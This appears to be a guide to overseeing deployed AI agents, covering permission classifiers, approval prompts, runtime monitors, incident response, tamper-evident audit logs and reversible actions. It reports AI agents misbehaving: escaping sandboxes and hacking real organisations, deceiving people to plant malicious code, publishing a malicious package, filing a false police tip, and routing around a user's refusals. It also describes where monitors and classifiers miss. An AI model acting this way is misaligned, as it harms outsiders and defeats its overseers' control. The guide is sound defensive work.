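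Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks switched off, so the classifier had almost no attacks left to stop. OpenAI's Codex has an equivalent mode called Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.8% of the time in that mode, compared with 19% when the agent had full access, though the two modes may differ in more than the reviewer.

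### Ambiguous requests and the 81% miss rate

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance: cancelling jobs, deleting old branches, restarting services and clearing out stored files. A typical request is "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". For each request, they listed what the agent was allowed to change and placed similar-looking items nearby that it had to leave alone.

The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 changes. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 changes that fell outside the permitted scope (81%, with an interval of 74% to 87%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted changes. Another Claude model labelled the actions, and a human checker agreed with 44 of the 50 labels they reviewed.

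Part of the 81% arises because the fixed rules allowed 93 of the changes without consulting the classifier. On the 160 changes it did review, the classifier missed 70% of the forbidden ones. It blocked the other 30%, but also blocked 32% of the permitted changes, so on these tasks its decisions hardly distinguished forbidden changes from permitted ones.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figure directly with Anthropic's 17%. Somebody had noticed each of Anthropic's 52 cases, which suggests that something about them stood out. Ji and colleagues built their cases so that little would stand out, with the forbidden job one digit away from the permitted one. An operator whose staff give vague instructions about shared systems will probably get a result closer to the one Ji and colleagues found. Most refund tickets are less ambiguous, since each belongs to one customer.

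A later study casts doubt on how many of the misses were errors of judgement. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks in November on newer versions of three coding agents. The checkers missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (54%), 78 of 84 in Codex (93%) and 28 of 35 in the open-source Qwen Code (80%). But 132 of those 143 actions broke a rule that wasn't in the request or in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose files. The benchmark permitted deleting only the user's own, which even a careful colleague couldn't have known without asking.

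The 54% for Claude Code is better than the 70% from spring, but the difference could be chance, because with only 24 actions the interval runs from about 35% to 72%. The classifier's decisions also vary between runs. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions twice more, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in the other.

### What improves the classifier

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated its scope. For a clean-up task, the sentence might limit deletion to files in the development environment that belonged to the user and to one named project. They submitted the same actions to the checkers again:

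| Agent | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-alarm rate, original request | False-alarm rate, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell together, which adjusting a classifier's strictness can't achieve. The agents also behaved better, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 complete reruns with the scope stated.

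Switching to a stronger checking model did not help by itself. Misses hardly changed in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code they fell from ten to one, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code blocks any action that gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the same change raised false alarms from 23 to 134.

The added sentences came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were complete and correct. Operators will forget things, and nobody has measured how well an incomplete statement works. Some misses were not caused by missing information. In one run, Codex's checker correctly classified 30 medium-risk actions as not properly authorised by the user but approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. An operator who can describe the permitted scope this precisely can often write it into the policy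 engine too, where no checker can overrule it.

Anthropic has changed the classifier since the spring study. It now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. When a command could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives a report of what would be lost before the command runs. It also checks whether the destination is public before code leaves the machine. It is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode.

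### Which actions still need a person

It is worth asking a person to approve an action when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, when the person knows something the classifier doesn't, and when such requests are rare enough for them to read each one. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic recommends careful human review and doesn't offer auto mode as a replacement.

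The customers in Vorwerck's article have reached similar conclusions, though Anthropic chose them to promote the product. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, turns off auto mode for production systems and checks each call by hand. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands outright.

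Nuro's approach suits actions that nobody should ever approve. In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 56% said they would never give an agent full administrator access, and 62% said they would never give it sensitive data. A deny rule blocks such actions without a prompt, so a tired person has no chance to click "allow".

Magnussen's rule would not suit the refund agent. A developer's agent may send a few messages a day, but the refund agent sends about 330, and a person who had to approve them all would soon stop reading. The shop could divide the work like this:

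| Action | Reviewer |
|---|---|
| Looking up the customer's own order | None; a fixed rule allows it |
| Replying to the customer | Action classifier |
| Refunding up to $100 | Action classifier, within the daily cap |
| Refunding more than $100 | A person |
| Resending a parcel after an address change | A person |
| Answering a report of a dangerous product | A person, if the model or classifier recognises it |
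| Paying a different card | None; the payment service refuses |

The person can review a batch of related actions as a single plan. Suppose an employee asks the agent to refund 30 customers after a faulty delivery. The plan would list every order, the reason and the total, so the reviewer could notice that one order appears twice or that five came from another warehouse. Both problems would be easy to miss in 30 separate prompts.

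Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. In Claude Code, the first option for approving a plan usually switches the session to auto mode, so the classifier reviews the steps that follow. The shop can enforce its plan more strictly because the plan is a list of payments. The harness can store the approved orders and amounts and reject any refund that isn't on the list.

The shop can also check that its reviewers are paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewer catches. One fake claim a week would give the shop about 50 results a year. The harness would need to cancel any planted refund that a reviewer approves. The paper also recommends rotating people between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approval, which would rule out an employee whose bonus depends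 on closing tickets.

### Wording the request

People can't judge a request that doesn't show what the action will do. For example, a prompt to run a script may give only the script's name, not the contents that make it dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

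The refund agent's raw tool call would be just as unhelpful. "issue_refund, order 90562, amount 140.00. Allow?" tells the reviewer nothing about whether the customer deserves the money. A better request would read:

> **Refund $140 to the customer's original card?**
>
> **Order 90562:** one coffee machine, $140, delivered on 3 June.
>
> **Why you are seeing this:** the amount is above the agent's $100 limit.
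>
> **The customer's claim (not verified):** the water tank arrived cracked. The customer did not attach a photo.
>
> **From our records:** two other refunds to this customer since March, $95 in total.
>
> **Can we undo it?** No. The shop can't take the money back from the customer's card.
>
> **Your options:** approve this refund; ask the customer for a photo; refuse and block further refunds on this order.

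The harness should fill in the order details and refund history from the shop's own records. If the agent wrote the whole request, an injected instruction in the ticket could lead it to describe a false claim as verified. The Singapore Consensus also mentions this kind of attack, in which reviewers see a harmless-looking summary.

The line about undoing the refund follows a recommendation from Salerno and colleagues, who found that practitioners care whether they can reverse an action but that prompts seldom make this clear. Yan's participants, who saw plain descriptions, refused far more than Anthropic's testers, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much the wording contributed.

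The last option deals with another problem that Salerno and colleagues found. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. The researchers recommend letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. At the shop, a plain refusal of the $140 refund would leave the agent free to try two $70 refunds, each below its limit. If the reviewer picks the last option, the harness rejects both.

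## Monitoring running agents and stopping them

A *monitor* follows an agent while it runs and looks for problems that earlier checks let through or that show up only across many actions. For example, forty modest refund claims from forty new accounts can each look reasonable to a reviewer who judges them one at a time. A monitor can be a simple rule, such as an alert when the day's refunds pass a set total, or a language model that reads everything the agent does.

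### What a monitor can watch

| What it watches | A warning sign at the shop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The agent asks for 40 different orders while handling one ticket | What a script does after a single "run script" call |
| Network traffic | A script tries to open a connection | Harm done through approved services, such as a refund for a false claim |
| Spending | Refunds reach $1,340, twice an ordinary day's total | Harm that costs no money, such as a leaked address |
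| The model's written reasoning | The model writes that a claim looks false but that a refund will close the ticket | Anything the model doesn't write down |

Spending is the easiest of these to watch. An alert on the monthly bill would have caught the $375-a-month database that a coding agent set up and that its owner overlooked for half a year. Network monitoring takes more work, but it doesn't rely on the harness to report what the agent did, so it also covers scripts and tools that nobody thought to log.

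Written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. Early in the run, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. A monitor reading the reasoning as it was written would have had a clear warning before the upload.

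That kind of warning is available only while models write down what they are considering. Developers worry that a model will learn to hide its reasoning if training rewards or penalises the reasoning it writes down. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally done this, and it changed its systems to make a repeat less likely.

A monitor also needs a description of what the agent is supposed to do. Anthropic advises outside testers to watch a model's reasoning, actions and network activity together, and to give the monitor a statement of what is in scope. The shop could give its monitor the permission table, which shows that the agent may email only the customer on the account. Without that rule, the monitor would have no basis for flagging an email to another address.

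### Blocking, halting and reviewing afterwards

A monitor that blocks actions decides before each one runs, as a policy engine does. This prevents the harm if the decision is right, but every action has to wait, and the monitor has only the record of the run so far. A monitor that halts the agent runs alongside it. It can take longer to decide without slowing the agent, but the agent keeps acting in the meantime. A review afterwards can't stop anything in the runs it covers, but it can use the complete record of each run, and the operator can search the same records again when a new concern comes up.

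OpenAI has built a monitor that can pause an agent's session during a long task and alert the user. It follows the whole run instead of judging single actions. According to AINews, the company's internal monitor reads each session's messages, reasoning and tool calls and assigns a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end. That is fast for a review, but an action from the first hour of a six-hour session may not get a rating until five and a half hours later.

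OpenAI offers developers who build agents on its models a monitoring system that can stop some conversations automatically. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, it can do this only if the developer's requests use certain features that let OpenAI recognise a continuation of the same conversation. For other requests through the same interface, the system can only send an alert, so developers who have set up alerts don't necessarily have automatic stopping. The system doesn't cover requests through another interface, Chat Completions.

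How much a halting monitor can save depends on how fast the damage happens. The payment service handles one refund every two seconds, so an attacker in control of the refund agent could take the full $2,000 daily cap in 20 refunds of $100, which needs about 40 seconds. An alert one minute later saves nothing that day. It does save the following days:

worst loss = daily cap × number of days until somebody stops the agent.

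If the shop takes three days to notice, it can lose $6,000, and if it takes 60 days, $120,000. The cap limits each day's loss, so the total depends on how soon the monitor catches the problem. A monitor that halts the run afterwards is no use against an action as fast and final as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. The operator needs a monitor that blocks the deletion before it happens, or a way to undo it.

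### Five stages of a response

When an agent's action triggers a monitor's alert, a person acknowledges the alert, somebody stops the run, and the operator tells the people affected. How soon the alert comes depends on what the monitor covers. How soon someone acknowledges it depends on who is on duty, and how soon the run stops depends on whether that person has the authority to act and a working switch. The investigation, or the company's reluctance to publish, can delay disclosure.

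Detecting a problem quickly doesn't guarantee that the agent will be stopped quickly. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in a September 2026 case at OpenAI, the alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

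In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent tries to break into, using 122 runs across seven models. It left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations.

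Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, during which it deceived real people about who it was. The agent also left public messages that later agents found and used. A monitor that examined each run separately could have missed that connection.

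The conduct began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine over an anonymity network. The team running the test started reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code and declared a security incident. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run, isolated the machines involved and disabled internal access to the most capable models. The institute published its account on 4 August, after notifying GitHub, the site that hosted the software project.

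Up to three days passed before the alert, but people stopped the agent no more than an hour after it. Detection was slow because nobody had built a monitor to watch the evaluation itself. The general monitor reacted to an unusual kind of traffic, not to the deception. If the agent had used only ordinary web connections, which the test allowed, it might have carried on for longer.

The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It credits human caution with preventing the worst outcomes. A maintainer of the software project refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. Neither worked for the institute, so part of its protection came from strangers who had not agreed to take part in a test. The sandbox also separated the agents from the institute's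 other systems, though no agent tried to break out. The institute concedes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

This is the institute's description of its own incident, and it planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But it is a frank description. It says that the decision to allow internet access had been acceptable for earlier models and that the institute was too slow to reconsider it as models improved. (The later replays, which looked into the model's reasons, don't change the timeline.)

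The institute is adding finer network controls and now requires a justification for internet access in each evaluation. It is also introducing a monitor that can flag or block actions during an evaluation. The network controls would stop an agent from contacting most outsiders, but not those it can reach through an approved site, such as a code-hosting service. The monitor is meant to catch those contacts, but this will work only if it can tell a download from an attempt to contact a stranger.

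### Detection times elsewhere

Three days was quick compared with other incidents that AI companies have disclosed:

| Incident | When the agent acted | When the operator found out | When the operator told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber ranges | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July |
| Anthropic's false police tip | 18 July | About two months later | 7 October |

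In a test environment from Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, three Claude models reached the real internet through a connection that should have been closed and broke into the systems of three organisations. In the worst case, a model accessed several hundred rows of live data in a database. Anthropic discovered the break-ins only by reviewing 141,006 finished runs. The two organisations it was able to contact in July hadn't noticed anything, so an operator can't count on victims to report a break-in.

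Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, about one in 23,500. Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It hasn't given the size of the sample. If a company reviews a random 1% of its runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of six bad ones is

1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 5.9%.

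A 10% sample has a 47% chance of including the bad run, and the reviewer still has to recognise it. Sampling works well for estimating how often a common problem occurs, but it can easily miss a rare one.

The malicious package on PyPI shows how much can happen during a short delay. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One of them was at a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials to gain further access.

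One company's disclosure also led another to look for incidents of its own. Kahn (2026) recounts in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* how thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox in July and hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. Anthropic started its own review two days after the disclosure and within a day had found incidents going back to April. If OpenAI had waited to disclose until its investigation finished at the end of August, the connection at Irregular might have stayed open for another month.

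A fault may not be fixed immediately, even when it is reported promptly. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* reports that a similar incident involving OpenAI's models occurred in the same testing environment on 29 July. Irregular has since told OpenAI that it has resolved the issues and added safeguards. OpenAI also promised to review its outside testing, including the conditions under which a run must stop.

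Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model submitted a tip to the police, falsely claiming to have seen someone near the scene. The tip took about two months to come to light, perhaps because submitting it looked so ordinary. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's October report, which said the model was told never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that compared each action with those rules would have found no violation. Network monitoring would have recorded a visit to a public website, which was part of the assigned task.

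The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Stopping the agent quickly would have made no difference, because a single action caused what little harm there was. If a detective had taken the tip seriously, an earlier warning would have let the police discard it.

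Disclosure can also take months at other companies. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government site for Medicare statistics in June, and that the authorities only heard about it in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

### What Anthropic changed in August

At the end of August, Anthropic described its response to the summer's incidents. The main addition is a classifier that monitors its internal security evaluations in real time. It looks for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or that unexpectedly gets internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

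This combines the advantages of blocking and halting. A blocked agent that is still running can look for another route, but it can't once the task has ended. Because the software stops the task automatically, the delay before a person responds matters much less.

The classifier suits the incidents at Irregular, where nobody expected internet access. It would be less useful against the conduct at AISI, because the institute had allowed internet access and the agents never tried to leave the sandbox. Its description doesn't cover the police tip for the same reason. Like any classifier, it will also miss some of the attempts it is meant to catch.

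Ending the task does little harm in an evaluation, because the company can run the test again. With the refund agent, a false alarm could stop work on a ticket after the money has gone out but before the customer gets an email, so the shop would need a list of half-finished tickets for staff to complete.

Anthropic also ran automated monitors over its recent evaluation transcripts to look for escapes and for mistakes people had made in configuring the sandboxes. In the runs that used its own sandbox tools, it found no model breaking through to forbidden outside systems. It found several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to harm outside the sandboxes. A search like this can uncover old faults that nobody reported, but it would miss problems outside those two categories, such as a model entering a false statement in a public form.

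The third change extended Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most advanced models. This monitoring can catch problems in everyday work, outside tests, and reveal patterns that build up over several sessions. It can't prevent the first instance of a problem, and some internal use remains unmonitored. Anthropic was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which should reduce the number of unmonitored runs.

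The company's response in October suggests that it did not consider these measures sufficient. Bot Mutiny reports that, after finding the police tip and other unintended actions, the company switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". The tip predates the August changes, so it doesn't prove that they failed. But the decision fits the rule that operators should remove any access they can't yet trust a monitor to watch.

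OpenAI has also widened its monitoring. By November, it was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

### Who answers an alert

More monitoring produces more alerts, and people may stop believing them. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use too long. Because real problems are rare, most alerts may be false, just as most of an action classifier's blocks can be mistaken. At the shop, false alarms on 1% of tickets would come to about 100 a month, too many to wake someone for each one.

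The shop can therefore sort its alerts by how much damage could follow before morning. It also needs a small alerting program that can suspend the agent's tokens and shut the agent down but do nothing else. This program must be separate from the harness, because the shop can't rely on a faulty harness to stop itself.

| Alert | What the program does at once | Who receives it | If nobody answers |
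|---|---|---|---|
| The policy engine refuses three calls on one ticket | Pauses the ticket | Support staff, in their usual queue | The ticket waits |
| Refunds pass $1,340 in 24 hours | Nothing yet | Dana, the support manager, by phone | It suspends the refund token after 15 minutes |
| A script tries to open a network connection | Stops the agent | Dana and the developer who maintains the harness, by phone | The agent stays stopped |

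After Christmas, the second alert might go off every day for good reasons, and Dana can raise the threshold in advance. For that alert, the procedure would run like this:

1. The program phones Dana. If she doesn't acknowledge the alert within five minutes, it phones the developer as well.
2. Anyone on the support team may stop the agent without asking Dana first. An unnecessary stop of one hour delays about 14 tickets, while an hour's hesitation during an attack can cost the rest of the daily cap.
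3. Whoever stops the agent suspends the refund token first, then the other tokens, and then shuts down every copy of the harness and any scripts still running. With the token suspended, the payment service refuses refunds even if somebody overlooks a copy.
4. If nobody acknowledges the alert within 15 minutes, the program suspends the refund token. An acknowledgement gives Dana another 30 minutes to stop the agent or record why the alert is harmless. If she does neither, the program suspends the token anyway.
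5. The developer checks that the agent has really stopped by looking at the payment service's records. OpenAI warns its own customers that a notice of a paused request confirms only that it registered the block, not that the agent's work has ended.
6. Staff compare what the agent did with what each ticket asked for, correct what they can and finish the half-done tickets by hand. They don't resubmit the stopped work automatically, because the agent might repeat the same actions.
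7. Dana tells affected customers within two days, even if nobody yet knows why it happened.
8. Only Dana or the developer may restart the agent, and only after one of them has written down what set off the alert and what has changed since.

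## Keeping audit records and making actions reversible

After somebody stops the agent, the shop's staff have to find out what it did on each ticket and correct what they can. They need an *audit log*, which records what the agent requested, what the policy engine allowed or denied, and under whose authority. They also need the agent's actions to still be reversible.

### What a record should contain

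Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit* lists three things an auditor needs for every decision: the policy in force, the agent's request, and the reason for allowing or denying it. A useful record also includes the agent's identity, the person it was acting for, anyone who approved the call, and the result.

The log must record the exact version of the policy because a rule's description can differ from the rule itself. The InfoQ article on the gateway design gives the permitted hours for changes as 09:00 to 17:00 UTC on weekdays, but its sample code reads the hour from a New York clock, so the two disagree for at least eight hours of every weekday. The log can identify a version by its *hash*, a short code that is computed from the policy file and changes if anyone alters the file.

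Suppose Dana, the support manager, approves the $140 refund for the coffee machine. The complete entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 48,213; 5 June 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Agent | refund-agent, copy 3, with the versions of its model, harness and instructions |
| Acting for | The shop's support team, on ticket 5120 from customer account 20718 |
| Request | Issue refund: order 90562, $140.00 |
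| What the agent had read | The ticket and the order record, as hashes that point to stored copies |
| Policy in force | Refund policy 14, with its hash |
| Decision | Escalate to a person: refund above $100 |
| Approver | Dana, at 10:41:52, with a copy of the request she saw |
| Result | Accepted by the payment service; confirmation RF-77102; original card, ending 4471 |
| Previous entry's hash | 9c1e… |

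The harness should write a short entry before the call runs and a full entry after the payment service replies. If the full entry is missing, the harness failed partway, and staff have to check with the payment service whether the money moved. If the log is unavailable, the harness should refuse refunds. A fault in the log then stops the agent, but an attacker can't hide a theft by disabling the log first.

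Two weeks later, the customer complains that her money never arrived. Dana can tell her when the shop sent it and to which card, and give her a confirmation number for her bank to trace. If the shop's accountant asks why the agent refunded more than $100, the entry shows that a rule sent the request to Dana and that she approved it. The copy of the request shows she had no photo of the damage.

The entry doesn't show whether the water tank was cracked, or why the model proposed a refund instead of a replacement. InfoQ notes that traditional logs record what happened but not why an agent acted. The shop could also store the model's written reasoning, though that may not match what produced the action.

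### Making tampering visible

Each entry contains the previous entry's hash, which links the log into a chain:

hash of entry *n* = H(contents of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. It is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output. Suppose someone changes $140 to $40 in entry 48,213. The entry's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 48,214. Correcting that copy changes the hash of entry 48,214, so the forger has to rewrite every later entry.

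A program can do that in seconds if it controls the whole log. It can also cut off the newest entries and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. The shop therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to a system that the log's administrators can't alter, such as one its accountant runs. Anyone can later recompute the chain and check it against the hashes stored there. If the shop sends a hash every hour, a forger could still change the entries written since the last hash, which cover about 40 calls at most on an ordinary day.

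A hash chain reveals changes but doesn't prevent them, so the log must also be stored where the agent can't alter it. A coding agent with a command line could delete a log on its own machine like any other file. The harness should send entries to a separate service, using a credential that only allows adding entries. The agent must not be able to read that credential, or it could add false entries.

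The chain also can't show whether an entry was correct when the harness wrote it. If a faulty harness records a $140 refund as $40, the chain preserves the wrong number. The payment service keeps its own list of refunds, so comparing it with the log every night would reveal the wrong amount and any refund missing from the log.

### What a log cannot show

Suppose white text in a ticket convinces the agent that staff have already verified a false claim for $90. The agent issues the refund with its own token, and the policy engine allows it because it is below $100. The log entry looks the same as one for an honest claim. Only the ticket's text reveals the manipulation, so the shop needs to keep a copy of what the agent read. If the fraudster simply lied about a broken kettle, the text would look normal too.

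An incident's classification also depends on its cause. Joint guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. Unauthorised payments can qualify. But the agencies count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. An investigator who has the tool calls but not the text that led to them can't tell which kind of incident occurred.

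The log reveals even less when an agent uses an employee's login, because it shows only the employee's name. Members of the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, report seeing this at private equity firms.

### Storage and privacy

Storing audit records for an agent like this one costs little. If it logs 1,000 entries a day at 2 kilobytes each, a year's entries take about 0.7 gigabytes. Thirty customer photos a day at 5 megabytes each would add about 55 gigabytes a year. A coding agent that reads whole files and makes hundreds of calls per request can produce far more data.

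Customers' privacy is a bigger concern. The order system limits the agent to one customer's orders at a time, but a log with the full text of every ticket collects everyone's names, addresses and complaints in one place. Some customers will describe injuries or illnesses. Tool results can also contain passwords and tokens, which the harness should remove before it writes an entry.

The shop can reduce the risk by storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the log. It can then delete old text without breaking the chain. A plain hash does not protect short text such as a phone number, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it, and deleting that value along with the text.

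Deciding how long to keep the text is harder. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 60 days, its July 2026 review would have missed the earliest break-ins, which dated from April. But if the shop keeps six months of tickets, a thief who gains access to them can take six months of customers' messages.

### How many organisations can audit their agents

In the October 2026 survey that Zorz reported, 70% of respondents said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, but only 49% said they could audit every action. The 70% may still require human approval for other actions.

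Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* that Illumio published the survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers from 10 markets. Illumio sells access controls, so it benefits if companies worry about this gap.

The answers also depend on the question. In the same survey, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, so at least 35% claimed this visibility but not a full audit.

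Two other surveys suggest a similar problem. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions* takes its figure from a January 2026 survey with 228 responses. Aembit, which sells access management for software and agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Pogorelec's (2026) *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* takes its figure from a survey by Palo Alto Networks, another security company.

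These numbers reflect what respondents believe about their records, and a company may not learn that its log is incomplete until it needs the log. The shop can find out sooner by picking ten old refunds at random and trying to reconstruct each one from the log alone.

### Legal and official duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act does not yet require operators to log an agent's actions or have a person oversee it. Those duties are part of the Act's rules for *high-risk* systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A shop's refund agent belongs to neither group, so these duties wouldn't apply to it even then.

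Four articles matter most for high-risk systems. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it.

| Article | What it will require | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | A system that can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Provider |
| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use | Provider |
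| 19 | Keeping the logs under the provider's control for at least six months | Provider |
| 26 | Assigning oversight to competent people, and keeping the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months | Deployer |

The logging rule, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires most systems' logs to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but it doesn't list the fields they must contain. Only systems that identify people remotely from biometric data have a minimum list, which includes the time of each use and the people who checked the results. Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains or any other protection against tampering, so a log could comply and still be much weaker than the shop's. The European Union's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) makes the six-month minimum subject to other laws, particularly those on data protection.

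These rules will not cover many existing systems. A high-risk system already in service when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing the model behind an agent might count as a significant change, so operators should get legal advice before doing this. The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order operators under its supervision to retain data and documents, but this duty arises only when the office issues an order.

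In the United States, the three agencies' key practices are voluntary. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers. One of the ten practices is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and another is to notify the government.

NIST's work on agent identity doesn't impose duties either. In February, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent, and how to link each action to a person's authorisation. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a November talk on NIST's next steps, reports that the centre received more than 600 formal responses. NIST has also published a blog post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

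Other laws still apply to an agent's actions. A shop has to account for its refunds whether a person or an agent issues them. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that financial regulators are furthest ahead, and that Britain's senior managers regime and the Australian regulator APRA both expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes.

### Ways to reverse an action

The shop can use a log to find a wrong refund, but not to get the money back. If staff can reverse an action, they can limit the damage without first working out whether a bug, an attacker or the model's judgement caused it.

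| Method | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Staged change | The agent prepares a change, which takes effect only when someone commits it | The reviewer doesn't read it, or the system runs something else |
| Delayed deletion | The system marks data for deletion but destroys it later | Nobody notices in time |
| Snapshot | The system saves a copy of the data at one moment, which staff can restore | Staff lose everything entered since, or the agent deletes the copy too |
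| Separately held backup | Another account, which the agent's tokens can't reach, holds a copy | The copy is too old, or restoring it takes too long |
| Compensating step | Staff take a new action to offset the old one | Some of the harm remains |

Backups need to be separate and recent. After the deletion at PocketOS, the founder had only a three-month-old copy to work from.

A staged change protects the operator only if the system runs exactly what the reviewer approved. InfoQ's design checks the hash of a proposed change against a list of registered hashes. The article acknowledges that its sample code doesn't tie that hash to the file that runs, so the file could differ from the approved change.

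### Railway's delayed deletion

Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes how the company combines a staged change with a delay when a customer deletes a storage volume through its dashboard:

1. The user prepares the deletion as a staged change and then confirms it.
2. Railway's server checks that the user may access that environment. For a destructive change, the user must also be an administrator and complete two-factor authentication if they have set it up.
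3. The server starts a background process that keeps a history of its steps and can recover after a crash.
4. The process marks the volume for deletion in 48 hours, records who requested it and emails the administrators.
5. If someone cancels within the 48 hours, the process removes the mark and restores the volume.
6. Otherwise, it disconnects the volume from running services, destroys the data on disk and ends the volume's backup schedules.

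If an error interrupts it, the process removes the deletion mark and reports the failure. An error before step 6 therefore leaves the data intact.

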